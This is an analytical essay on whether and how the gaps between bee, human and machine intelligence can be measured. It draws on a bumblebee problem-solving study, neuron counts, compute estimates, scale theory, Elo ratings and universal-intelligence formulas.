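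A fairer comparison uses only the first choices. Of the 23 bees that succeeded, 16 chose the right compartment first and seven chose the wrong one. If the other seven bees, which failed, also went to the wrong compartment, the split is 16 to 14, about what chance would produce. If they never got the ball into either compartment, the split is 16 to 7, and chance would produce a result at least that good about one time in 20. The first choices alone are weak evidence that the bees knew where to take the ball.

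The researchers also have evidence from how the bees moved. They tracked the bees and the ball on video, recorded where each bee looked before it started pushing, and noted whether it corrected its course. Bhambore says the successful bees moved in a more directed way. This fits with having a goal, although bees that took a direct route by luck would also have been more likely to succeed. Ece Nur Akmeşe, a co-author, describes bees that wandered with no apparent direction and then suddenly performed an efficient series of actions. If a bee regularly inspected the flower, went back for the ball and brought it straight there, that would be hard to explain as play.

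Several scientists not involved in the study find it convincing. Lars Chittka compares the bees to a person who sees that a light bulb needs changing, fetches a ladder from another room and brings it to the right spot. He thinks the bees' behavior is even more impressive than that of Köhler's chimps, because the chimps could see the banana the whole time. James Nieh, who studies bees at the University of California San Diego, makes the more modest claim that bees can remember where a hidden goal is and move an object in relation to it.

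The study shows that bumblebees can use an object in a way nobody trained them to. The evidence that they planned to do so is suggestive, and repeating the hidden-compartment test with a control group that had no flower would make it much clearer.

### What counts as insight

Prisco reports that the study suggests bumblebees have insight, and describes insight as an understanding of cause and effect that doesn't rely on trial and error. The title of the *Science* paper refers only to "spontaneous problem-solving". The researchers say they aren't claiming that bees think like humans, and in the study they stop short of calling the rolled ball a tool.

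The word "insight" causes confusion because psychologists use it for two different things. As Shupe (2024) explains in *The irreconcilability of insight*, people who study humans usually mean the sudden awareness of a solution, often after getting stuck and then seeing the problem in a new way. A common test is to join nine dots in a square grid with four straight lines without lifting the pencil. People tend to stay inside the square until they realise that the lines can go beyond it. Researchers rely heavily on people's reports of an "aha" moment to tell whether they had an insight or worked the answer out step by step.

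Animals can't give such reports, so researchers look for new solutions that don't seem to come from training or trial and error. Shupe argues that this is a different phenomenon and that we would learn nothing about human insight from even a perfect animal experiment of this sort. She suggests asking instead whether the animal can reason about means and ends.

Whether the bees had insight depends on which definition we use. In 1929, the psychologist Norman Maier defined it as the ability "to bring together spontaneously two elements of past experience". The bees seem to have done roughly that with the flower and the ball. The evidence is weaker if insight must be sudden and free of errors. Bhambore says they solved the task without trial and error, but Loukola told NPR that some bees needed more time and made more mistakes before they succeeded. Nobody knows whether a bee has anything like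 an "aha" moment. The researchers had no way to track signs of one, but they hope to look for them with slow-motion cameras.

Combining past experiences may also take less understanding than it seems. In 1984, Robert Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons to push a box towards a target and, separately, to climb on a box and peck at a toy banana. When the banana hung out of reach with the box off to one side, the pigeons pushed the box under it and climbed up. Epstein and colleagues wrote that this met Köhler's criteria for insight, yet the pigeons had learned each part of the solution through ordinary reward training. Nobody had trained the bees to climb on the ball or to push it towards a target, so their behaviour is somewhat better evidence of a new solution, unless they were just playing.

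### What no bee has been shown to do

Nobody has shown that a bee can pick the right object for a job. Bhambore wants to test this next by letting bees choose between objects that would work and objects that wouldn't. A bee that understood why the ball helped should avoid one too small to stand on. Each bee in the main experiment had only one attempt at one problem, so nobody knows whether a bee that has used a ball to reach a flower would realize that a block could work too.

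There is also no good evidence that bees can compare relations with other relations, learn a grammar or explain why a method works. Future experiments could shorten this list. Before June 2026, it would have included solving Köhler's problem, and Raihani had to revise a book on animal intelligence because an experiment showed that bees could solve it. But if bees passed one more test, we still couldn't judge from that how close they are to humans in general.

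Success rates depend heavily on how well a test suits the species. In a 2011 study, only one of three Asian elephants moved an object into place and stood on it to reach food. If we ranked animals by this type of problem, bumblebees would come out above elephants. But researchers designed the bees' test around a ball, which bees enjoy rolling, and a blue ring that they had learned to seek out. Other tests would give a quite different order. The same species of bumblebee can't tell whether a coiled string is attached to a flower, which most people would see at a glance.

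A single task may need very few neurons, as Chittka and Niven argued. Loukola told Scientific American that the number of neurons does not correlate with cognitive abilities. His experiment shows that an animal with about a million neurons can solve the problem it tested, but it can't show how many other problems a larger brain could solve.

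## Comparing brains by neurons, synapses and computation

Counting the parts of a brain avoids the problem of designing a fair test, because researchers can count a bee's neurons whether or not it understands a task or wants sugar. The counts also have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one brain has 100,000 times as many neurons as another. It is less clear what such a ratio implies about intelligence.

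### The counts

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons | Synapses | Neurons relative to the bee, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee worker | About 1 mg | About 1 million | About 1 billion | 0 |
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 71 million | – | 1.9 |
| Chimpanzee | 400 g | 20–40 billion | – | 4.3–4.6 |
| Human | 1,400 g | 86 billion | 100–1,000 trillion | 4.9 |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | – | 5.4 |

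The last column shows how many factors of ten separate each animal from the bee. A mouse, for example, has 71 times as many neurons as a bee, which is about 10 to the power 1.9. The elephant figures come from the brain of one adult male, examined in *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014). The chimpanzee's neuron range is the one Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* gives for great apes in general. Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole mammal brain, so the human figure is a rough estimate and the table leaves the others blank.

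Many recent neuron counts rely on a method from 2005. Researchers blend a brain into a liquid of loose cell nuclei, stain the nuclei, count them in a few small samples and scale up to the whole brain. Godfrey, Swartzlander and Gronenberg (2021), in *Supplementary material from Allometric analysis of brain cell number in Hymenoptera*, describe the method as a useful way to study insects. They counted about 613,000 brain cells in the honeybee, a figure quoted by albertcardona in *The honeybee brain hosts over 600,000 neurons*. Older estimates are higher. For example, BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in brain* lists 960,000 neurons. The new count also includes cells that aren't neurons, so the number of neurons should be lower still.

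A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a bee's has about 1 million, a ratio of 86,000, or 10^4.9. Across the older and newer bee counts and the full range of human estimates from Goriely, the ratio could be anywhere from about 64,000 to 160,000, or 10^4.8 to 10^5.2.

Insect cell counts can vary a lot with the method. *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* (Raji and Potter, 2021) reported about 199,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. The more recent *Sexual dimorphism in the cell number of the adult Drosophila brain* reported only about 121,000 nuclei in female brains, counting cells of all types. An error of that size would matter in a study of flies, but it is tiny compared with the 86,000-to-1 ratio of human to bee neurons.

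Synapse totals are less certain. In a forum post comparing bees with machine learning, guicost takes the figure of a billion synapses for the bee from a 2001 review. For humans, *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halves the result because each synapse joins two neurons. If the average is 7,000, a human brain has about 300 trillion synapses, or 300,000 times as many as a bee's. The usual range for humans, 100 to 1,000 trillion, gives ratios from 100,000 to a million.

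### More neurons without more intelligence

An elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but few people think it is more intelligent. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found 97.5 per cent of the elephant's neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The extra neurons may process signals from the trunk or the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate. The elephant's cerebral cortex weighs twice as much as a human's but has only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with 16.3 billion in the human cortex.

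Herculano-Houzel and colleagues take this as support for the idea that humans owe their abilities to the large number of neurons in the cortex. But humans may not have the most cortical neurons either. In 2014, Mortensen and colleagues used a different counting method and reported about 37 billion neurons in a pilot whale's neocortex, the main part of the cortex.

Bees don't have a cortex, so we would need a substitute to extend this idea to them. One candidate is the mushroom bodies, a bee's main learning centres, which contain about a third of its neurons. The human cortex has about 50,000 times as many neurons as the mushroom bodies, which is not very different from the ratio for whole brains. But a neuron in a mushroom body may do more or less than one in the cortex.

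Neuron counts are also a poor guide to intelligence among insects. According to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, a cockroach has about 1.2 million neurons and a male honeybee about 1.15 million, compared with 810,000 for a worker. Yet it is the workers that forage and learn the way between flowers and the hive. About 430,000 of a worker's neurons are in the optic lobes, which process visual signals.

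Barrett and Godfrey (2026), in *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, found an average of 1.44 million brain cells in females of *Centris pallida*, a solitary desert bee. This is more than twice the new honeybee count, which used the same method. Large males of the species had 980,000 cells and small ones 800,000, but both had about the same number outside the optic lobes.

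Some insects have far fewer neurons than bees. In Stolte (2021), *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*, the neuroscientist Wulfila Gronenberg estimates that a desert harvester ant has about 90,000 brain cells. He thinks ants need fewer than bees because they don't fly and rely more on scent than on vision. A fairy wasp has fewer than 10,000 neurons, but it can walk, fly, mate and find a host for its eggs.

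A smaller brain does not have proportionally fewer neurons of every kind, so the ratio between two brains' total neuron counts can differ greatly from the ratios for particular kinds. *Maximized complexity in miniaturized brains* compares the honeybee with a parasitic wasp that has about 37,000 neurons. The bee has 26 times as many neurons in total, but only about twice as many that use serotonin and 3.5 times as many that use dopamine, two chemicals that adjust the activity of other neurons.

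Brain mass is even less informative than the number of neurons. Scientific American notes that a cow's brain is over 100 times as large as a mouse's, though the cow is no smarter. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains do, so a brain twice as heavy has only about 60 per cent more neurons, while in primates it has roughly twice as many. Neuron density also varies. A honeybee's brain has around 800,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, while *Cell Densities in the Mouse Brain* gives an average of about 93,000 for mouse cortex.

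### Brain size relative to the body

Large animals have more skin to feel with and more muscle to control, so part of a large brain may do work that has little to do with intelligence. The encephalization quotient (EQ) is meant to correct for this by dividing an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size. In mammals, expected brain mass grows roughly as the ¾ power of body mass, so an animal 16 times as heavy as another should have a brain 8 times as heavy.

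An encephalization quotient (EQ) of 1 means that an animal's brain is as heavy as expected for its body size. Scientific American gives humans an EQ of 7.5, bottlenose dolphins 5.3, the highest-scoring monkeys 4.8 and oxen 0.5. EQ ranks humans first, but it ranks other animals less well. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues note that capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than great apes, though the apes behave more flexibly. The same researchers give the African elephant an EQ of 1.3, similar to a squirrel's. Another paper, *Aging*, puts living elephants at about 2.0, so an animal's EQ also depends on how it is calculated.

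Dividing brain mass by body mass would not help, because small animals tend to have proportionally larger brains. The brain makes up about 2.5 per cent of body weight in humans but 15 per cent in some of the smallest ants, according to *The scaling and allometry of organ size associated with miniaturization in insects*. EQ corrects for this tendency among mammals. A honeybee weighs about a tenth of a gram, far less than any mammal, so to calculate its EQ we would have to extend the mammal curve well beyond the data used to draw it.

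A small change in the curve's exponent makes a large difference to how bees compare with humans. If we use the ¾ power and set the curve so that humans score 7.5, the expected brain for a bee is about 8 milligrams, and its actual brain of 1 milligram gives it an EQ of 0.12. Some versions of the formula use the ⅔ power instead. With the human score still set at 7.5, the expected brain is about 25 milligrams and the bee's EQ falls to 0.04. Humans are about 60 times as encephalized as bees on the first calculation and nearly 190 times on the second.

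We could fit a new curve to insects, but then a bee's score, like an IQ, would show only its position within its own group. Even one species may not follow a single curve. Barrett and Godfrey found that brain mass in *Centris pallida* increased as the 0.46 power of body mass in females but only the 0.21 power in males. These powers are often lower within a species than across species, but the difference between the sexes shows how much expected brain mass can depend on the comparison group.

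### Bees against an image classifier

Another way to compare a bee's brain with a very different system, such as a computer model, is to estimate the compute of each, meaning the amount of calculation it performs. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used estimates of human brain compute to forecast when AI would transform the world. To support this method, she argued that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of compute.

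In *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* (2021), guicost tested this claim with an experiment from 2004. Bees flew past a sample picture and then chose among four others showing a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. They first learned to pick the exact match for the sample. When tested with new pictures, they picked one from the same category about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

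For the machine, guicost uses a 2019 model that learned each category from a single example. The model picked the right category out of five 73 per cent of the time. The bees chose from four options, so guicost converted their score to an estimated 55 per cent with five. But the bees saw the pictures at a very low resolution, about 20 by 20 pixels, and two of their categories were hard to tell apart, so the two performances seemed roughly comparable.

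A bee's brain doesn't do arithmetic like a computer's, so guicost estimated how much arithmetic a simulation of it would need:

- A billion synapses, each carrying a signal 0.3 times a second at a cost of 10 operations, need 3 billion operations a second.
- A million neurons, each needing 10,000 operations a second to decide when to fire, need another 10 billion.
- About a third of this total, or 4 billion, goes to the mushroom bodies.
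- If a bee takes five seconds to choose, it uses about 20 billion operations per picture.

The model needed about 20 million, or 1,000 times fewer. If AI had the same advantage over humans, it would need much less compute to match them than Cotra had assumed, and her median forecast for transformative AI would move from 2050 to 2035. But guicost was unsure of the result and suggested 2045. The five seconds were a guess, and the figures for compute per neuron and synapse came from estimates for humans that could be wrong by a factor of 100.

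The main objection, raised by Rohin Shah and others, is that a bee's brain also has to judge distances, detect movement and keep the bee in the air, while the model could only classify pictures. Poor motivation may also have lowered the bees' score. Shah guessed that a fairer comparison would cut the advantage from 1,000 to about 20. Another commenter pointed out that the estimate counted the compute to run the model but not the much larger amount to train it. The bees also needed far fewer examples than the model had seen in training.

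The objection about other abilities seems decisive if we want to compare intelligence rather than forecast hardware needs. guicost notes that a human brain uses a few quadrillion operations to add two numbers, while a computer can do it with one. Nobody concludes from this that a pocket calculator is more intelligent than a person.

### Intelligence as the logarithm of compute

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that an AI model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On this view, each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence. The view has some support from language models, whose errors in predicting text tend to fall smoothly as developers multiply the compute.

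An argument on an AI forum connects this claim with IQ. As developers add training compute, a model's chance of solving a given problem rises along an S-shaped curve. On a typical set of problems, it rises from 10 to 90 per cent with about ten times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). People's chances of answering a question on an IQ test follow a similar curve as IQ increases, rising from 10 to 90 per cent over about 50 points. By this argument, a tenfold increase in effective training compute is worth roughly 50 IQ points, though the figure could be from 25 to 100.

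One commenter objected that the curves partly reflect test design, because people choose problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for current models. The conversion also implies that two people 50 IQ points apart differ tenfold in effective compute, although human brains don't vary nearly that much in size or energy use. The argument's author suggests that some brains may use their compute more efficiently. If efficiency can make up for less compute among people, it can do so between species too, so we can't infer a species' intelligence from its compute alone.

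If we apply the logarithmic rule to brains anyway, humans are about five steps above bees, where each step is a factor of ten, because guicost's estimates of compute per neuron and synapse imply that a human brain needs about 90,000 to 300,000 times as much compute as a bee's. We get this ratio by multiplying the counts of neurons and synapses by fixed numbers, so it is not evidence independent of those counts.

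A superintelligence would then need about 100,000 times the compute of a human brain to be as far above us as we are above bees. For the bee-human gap to be only a tenth of the human-superintelligence gap, the superintelligence would need 10^50 times our compute. By the forum argument's estimate, all the computers the solar system could ever power might have 10^25 times the compute of today's AI chips. Even allowing for how far those chips already exceed one brain, 10^50 times our compute looks unattainable.

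So the logarithmic rule, which people usually cite to show how AI will improve, counts against the claim that humans are only slightly above bees. If intelligence instead grew in direct proportion to compute, the gap between bees and humans would be only about a hundredth of the gap between humans and a machine with 100 times our compute, much as on the linear scale of efficiency.

We have good reasons to doubt that the logarithmic rule carries over from language models to brains. Developers usually test it on models that have similar designs and training data and differ mainly in size and amount of training. Bees and humans also differ in brain design, body and experience. If we go by neurons, the rule puts an elephant half a step above a human. It puts chimpanzees only 0.3 to 0.6 of a step below us, or about a tenth of the distance from bees to humans. If that tenth includes language and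 science, equal steps in neurons don't correspond to equal steps in ability.

It is also unclear what counts as training a brain. If we count only what an animal learns in its lifetime, a bee has six weeks to learn, compared with 20 years for a person. Combined with the difference in brain compute, this widens the gap from five steps to about seven. But much of what a bee can do comes from evolution, and nobody knows how to count hundreds of millions of years of natural selection as training compute.

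Converting the comparison to IQ gives a bee a score of minus 400, an even stranger result. In the forum argument, the compute needed to run a model grows as the square root of the compute needed to train it, so ten times as much running compute corresponds to about 100 IQ points. A bee is five tenfold steps below an average person, whose IQ is 100.

Increasing size also creates different problems for brains than for computers. As a brain grows, its signals have further to travel and wiring takes up more of its volume. Doubling the width of a nerve fibre doubles its energy use but speeds up its signals by only about 40 per cent, according to Scientific American. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian therefore thinks that adding neurons probably brings diminishing returns. This agrees loosely with the logarithmic rule, but it gives no reason to expect brains to improve at the same rate as language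 models, or at a constant rate from a bee to a human.

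## When one gap between minds can be called larger than another

The bee, the human and the superintelligence come in the same order whether intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute or in direct proportion to it, but the spacing between them differs. Anyone who calls one gap larger than the other therefore has to justify the spacing as well as the order.

### What the order alone can tell us

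If we know only that a superintelligence is more intelligent than a human and that a human is more intelligent than a bee, we can score the bee 0, the human *k* and the superintelligence *k* + 1, where *k* is any positive number. These scores respect the order. The bee-human gap is *k* and the human-superintelligence gap is 1, so the bee-human gap is a thousand times the other if *k* = 1,000 and a thousandth of it if *k* = 0.001.

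Scoring the three minds, say at 10, 20 and 90, doesn't help if the scores show only their order. We can stretch or compress parts of the line so that 10 moves to 0, 20 to *k* and 90 to *k* + 1, while every other mind keeps its place in the order. An ordinal scale allows any such change, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, so the order gives no reason to prefer one value of *k* over another.

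Some comparisons hold however the scale is stretched. If chimpanzees are between bees and humans, the chimp-human gap is smaller than the bee-human gap on every scale, because the larger gap contains the smaller one. For the same reason, a bee is always further from Einstein than an average person is. But neither the bee-human gap nor the human-superintelligence gap contains the other, so which is larger depends on the scale. The same is true of the gap from a bee to an average person and the gap from an average person to Einstein.

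### What an interval scale adds

On an interval scale, we may only multiply every score by the same positive number *a* and then add the same number *c*. If the original scores are *b* for the bee, *h* for the human and *s* for the superintelligence, the new bee-human gap is

(*ah* + *c*) − (*ab* + *c*) = *a*(*h* − *b*)

and the new human-superintelligence gap is *a*(*s* − *h*). When we divide one by the other, *a* cancels as well, which leaves (*h* − *b*)/(*s* − *h*), the same ratio as before. With scores of 10, 20 and 90, for example, the first gap is a seventh of the second. If we double each score and add 32, we get 52, 72 and 212, and the first gap is still a seventh of the second.

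On an interval scale, a ten-point step represents the same difference at the bottom as at the top, so one gap can be larger than another. But someone first has to show that the scale is an interval scale.

### "A thousand times smarter"

Masayoshi Son, the head of the technology investor SoftBank, told a conference in 2017 that within 30 years a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times the average human's (Pressman, 2017, *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*). By 2024 he was talking about a superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than a human (Daniel, 2024, *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*).

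Multiples like these need a ratio scale, and IQ isn't one. The average IQ is 100 only because test makers chose that number. A thousand times the average is 100,000, which is 6,660 standard deviations above it. If test makers had set the average at 50 and kept the same spread, a thousand times the average would be only 3,330 standard deviations above it. If they had set it at 0, a thousand times the average would also be 0, so a computer with that score would be only as smart as the average person.

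If "10,000 times smarter" did have a meaning, subtracting one level of intelligence from another would make the gap between bee and human tiny beside the gap between human and superintelligence, as it did on Yudkowsky's standard of efficiency. But a scale with a true zero also lets us compare minds by division. If the human is 10,000 times as intelligent as the bee, both steps multiply intelligence by 10,000, and it would be reasonable to call them equal.

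### One set of facts, several answers

Whether we subtract or divide matters a lot when the numbers are far apart. In the next table, the bee's million units and the human's 86 billion are based on their neuron counts. The machine's 10^15 units are invented.

| Scale | Bee | Human | Machine | Bee-human gap as a share of the whole span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10^6 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 10^15 | 0.009% |
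| Square root | 1,000 | 293,000 | 31.6 million | 0.9% |
| Logarithmic (base ten) | 6 | 10.9 | 15 | 55% |

The gap between human and machine is about 11,600 times the gap between bee and human on the linear scale, but it is the smaller of the two on the logarithmic scale. We include the square root to show that other curves are possible, and they would give other percentages.

Test scores have the same problem, even though they seem to measure ability more directly. Suppose a bee answers 5 per cent of the questions on a test correctly, a human 90 per cent and a machine 99 per cent.

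| Measure | Bee | Human | Machine | Bee-human gap | Human-machine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage right | 5 | 90 | 99 | 85 | 9 |
| Log-odds of a right answer | −2.9 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Questions per mistake | 1.05 | 10 | 100 | 8.9 | 90 |

The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so they are 9 for the human and 99 for the machine. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The bee-human gap is more than nine times the human-machine gap by percentage, about twice as large by log-odds, and only a tenth as large by questions per mistake. Someone counting marks has a reason to use percentages, while someone deciding whether to let a machine run a power station has a reason to use questions per mistake.

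Some test designers favor log-odds because of the Rasch model, in which a person's log-odds of answering a question correctly equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Linacre (1994), in *Measurement Theory*, therefore treats test marks as ordinal but the units the model builds from them as interval. This is reasonable when the model fits people's actual answers, but nobody has a set of questions for which it fits bees and people together.

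### How spacing changed a finding about schools

Economists have run into this problem in real data. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3* (2012), Bond and Lang start with a made-up test of three skills that children always learn in the same order. Two groups of 20 children take it. In each group, two children have none of the skills and two have all three. Of the other 16 in the first group, 14 have one skill and two have two. In the second group, two have one skill and 14 have two.

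If each skill counts for one point, the second group is ahead by 0.6 points on average, or about 0.73 standard deviations. But the skills may not be equal steps. The gap shrinks to zero if the second skill adds almost nothing compared with the others, and grows to 1.20 standard deviations if it is the only one that matters much.

Bond and Lang then looked at reading scores of black and white American children. The gap in third grade was between 0.5 and 0.7 standard deviations and did not depend much on the scale, but the estimate of how much it had grown since kindergarten did. Among scales that ranked the children in the same order, some showed no growth at all and others doubled the published estimate. Measuring growth requires comparing a gap among low scores with a gap among higher ones, as we do when we compare the bee-human gap with the human-superintelligence gap. Such a comparison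 can depend much more on the choice of scale than the measurement of a single gap does.

### An agreed order of AI systems would not be enough

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, raises the same difficulty about AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He asks how fast AI could improve if AI systems did more and more of the work of designing their successors, and his equations require a number for capability. People don't agree on what intelligence is, but Ord thinks fewer have noticed a second problem. Even if everyone ranked all AI systems in the same order, it would be very unclear "what cardinal structure this should have", meaning which numbers to assign them.

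His example is chess, where researchers rate programs with Elo scores, which are used to predict who will win a game. The programs' scores have risen roughly linearly over time. But an Elo score is the logarithm of a more basic measure of a player's strength, and on that measure the programs have improved exponentially. So "linear" and "exponential" can both describe the same history of games. Progress could also speed up on one natural scale while slowing down on another.

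Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of measure. Ord asks whether capability could grow past every limit within a finite time, and the answer is the same for a measure and its logarithm, because if one grows without limit, so does the other. The answer can change if we switch to a measure that has a maximum. The average time between a system's mistakes could go to infinity while its share of right answers rose only to 100 per cent. In the test example, a flawless machine would be infinitely far above the human in questions per mistake but only ten percentage points ahead in marks.

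### Units that predict something

We can measure length in units because lengths can be physically added. Two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres. We can't add minds this way. Together, 86,000 bees have about as many neurons as one person, but they don't form a mind that can do algebra.

In 1860 the psychologist Gustav Fechner tried to find a unit for sensations, which, like minds, can't be laid end to end. He assumed that all just noticeable differences, such as the smallest increase in loudness a listener can detect, were equal steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics such as the physicist Norman Campbell objected that experiments had shown only the order of sensations. A scale of minds built from just noticeable differences would have another problem, because a chimp and a professor would notice different ones.

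A better way to justify a unit is to show that equal differences on the scale predict equal differences in something observable. In a later paper, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang replaced each test score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually got. A step on this scale represents the same amount of schooling anywhere on the scale. After they corrected for measurement error, the gap between black and white children was roughly constant from grade to grade.

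Elo ratings do something similar with games. They use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength. A player's chance of winning is that player's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. This chance depends only on the difference between the logarithms of the two strengths (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026, *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*). In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, whether the players are beginners or masters.

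This claim is useful because it could turn out to be false. Suppose Ann beats Bob three times out of four, and Bob beats Carl three times out of four. The odds are three to one in both pairings, so the model predicts odds of nine to one for Ann against Carl, or nine wins in ten. If predictions like this keep coming true, we have evidence that the step from Carl to Bob is as large as the step from Bob to Ann.

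Predictions from Elo ratings don't always come true. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show that players can have a consistent order even when the gaps between them don't add up. Suppose Ann beats both Bob and Carl in 55 per cent of games, but Bob beats Carl in 95 per cent. If each pair plays equally often, Bob gets a higher Elo rating than Ann, although she wins most of their games. Sometimes players have no consistent order, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites evidence of this from Go programs and human chess players.

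Where the predictions hold, they give some support to logarithmic spacing, because an extra 100 Elo points always multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. An extra unit of strength helps a weak player a lot and a strong player hardly at all. Strengths and Elo ratings give the same win rates, however, so we could still choose to subtract strengths.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 versions of a program to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Over the range where compute helped, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points, and a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. The win rate would be the same if each player drew as many random numbers as it had units of compute and the highest number won. Multiplying compute by the same factor therefore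 added the same number of Elo points, but only among programs of one design playing one game.

### Could a bee have an Elo rating?

To rate bees and humans together, we would need a contest that both can enter. In most of the contests people think of as tests of intelligence, the human would win every time, so we could not measure the gap from the results. As *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains, L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that if the players fall into two groups and one group won every game against the other, no finite ratings fit the results best, because widening the gap between the groups always improves the fit.

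Statisticians can get round this by adjusting the results. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) describes a way to transform the wins and losses so that a single set of finite ratings always exists. But the size of the gap may then depend more on the adjustment than on the players. Suppose we credit each side with an extra half-win. If humans win all of 100 games, their lead is about 920 Elo points. If they win all of 1,000 games, it is about 1,320, even though the bees have got no worse and we have only watched more games.

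A chain of intermediate players would be better. Chess beginners never beat grandmasters, but they sometimes beat slightly better players, who sometimes beat players better still. For a task such as learning which colour comes with food, we might find a chain from bees through fish, rats and monkeys to people, in which each animal sometimes beats the next. We could then add up the steps to measure the gap between bees and humans in a real unit.

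Even then, the gap would apply only to that task. Jones found that the distance between random and perfect play in Hex grew by about 500 Elo points each time he made the board one cell wider. Neither type of player had changed, so this distance is a property of the game. We could not infer from a 2,000-point human lead over bees in learning colours how far ahead humans are in planning, and bees would lead in steering by polarised light.

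### Trade-offs between components

Conjoint measurement, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey introduced in 1964, can produce a unit without any contests. It starts with two components that together determine a result, as the temperature and pressure of a gas determine its volume. We only need to know which combinations give more of the result and which give the same amount.

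Suppose an animal's success at some task depends on its memory and its practice. An animal that can remember three items and has had 20 practice trials does exactly as well as one that can remember four items and has had 10. Being able to remember a fourth item therefore improves success as much as the extra 10 trials. If an animal with four items and 20 trials also matches one with five items and 10 trials, the fifth item improves success as much as those 10 trials too. The two steps in memory are therefore equal, and to show this we only had to judge whether one animal did better than, worse than or as well as another.

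This doesn't contradict the proof that an order alone can't determine the sizes of the gaps. That proof used the order of three minds, but here we have the order of many combinations of memory and practice. If we stretched the memory scale, in most cases we could no longer predict that order by adding the values for memory and practice.

The method works only if the components really do add up, and we can test this. Write M1, M2 and M3 for three levels of memory, from lowest to highest, and P1, P2 and P3 for three levels of practice. Suppose experiments show that M2 with P1 does at least as well as M1 with P2, and that M3 with P2 does at least as well as M2 with P3. If the components add up, then:

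- M2 + P1 ≥ M1 + P2
- M3 + P2 ≥ M2 + P3

If we add these and cancel M2 and P2, we get M3 + P1 ≥ M1 + P3. So an animal with the best memory and the least practice must do at least as well as one with the worst memory and the most practice. If it does worse, memory and practice don't simply add up, and this method gives us no unit.

Perrier suggests using conjoint measurement to build scales for AI, for example where a system trades performance against efficiency. Jones's Hex programs come close to an example of this. With each tenfold increase in training compute, a program could keep the same Elo rating using about a fifteenth of the compute during play. This ratio held until search during play reached the minimum.

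In Bitterman's experiment with bees, eight large sugar drops and sixteen small ones made two odours about equally attractive, which gives one such balance point. With more such points, we might build a scale for how strongly a bee has learned something. To compare bees with people, we would have to find out how much extra practice a bee needs to match a person. For a simple colour task, it might need only a few more trials, or none.

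No amount of practice seems to be enough for a bee to learn grammar. Conjoint measurement requires that enough of one component can always make up for a lack of the other. If bees lack a whole type of thought, as some people think, this condition fails, and the gap between bees and humans on tasks like grammar can't be measured in units of practice.

The human-superintelligence gap might be different. If Deutsch is right that humans can understand anything with enough time and memory, extra time could make up for our slower thinking, and we could measure the gap in years, even if it was longer than a human lifetime. We could then call the bee-human gap larger without choosing between a linear and a logarithmic scale, because no number of years would close it.

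## Attempts to build one scale for animals, humans and machines

Some researchers try to derive a unit of measurement from the tasks instead of from the minds that attempt them. If they can calculate a task's difficulty without watching anyone do it, the same figure applies to a bee, a person and a computer program.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. In their framework, an agent acts repeatedly, and each time the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to learn what earns reward. People train animals in much the same way.

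In one example, someone tosses two coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps the coins. The best policy is always to guess one head if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change the guess.

An agent's *universal intelligence* is

Υ = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*

The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in an environment. *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while most irregular strings need a program about as long as themselves.

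There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. The factor 2^(−*K*) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An agent that bets on the simple pattern should do well on average, so simple environments have to count for more.

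Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. A bee that learns which colour comes with food does something similar, so it would presumably outrank Deep Blue too.

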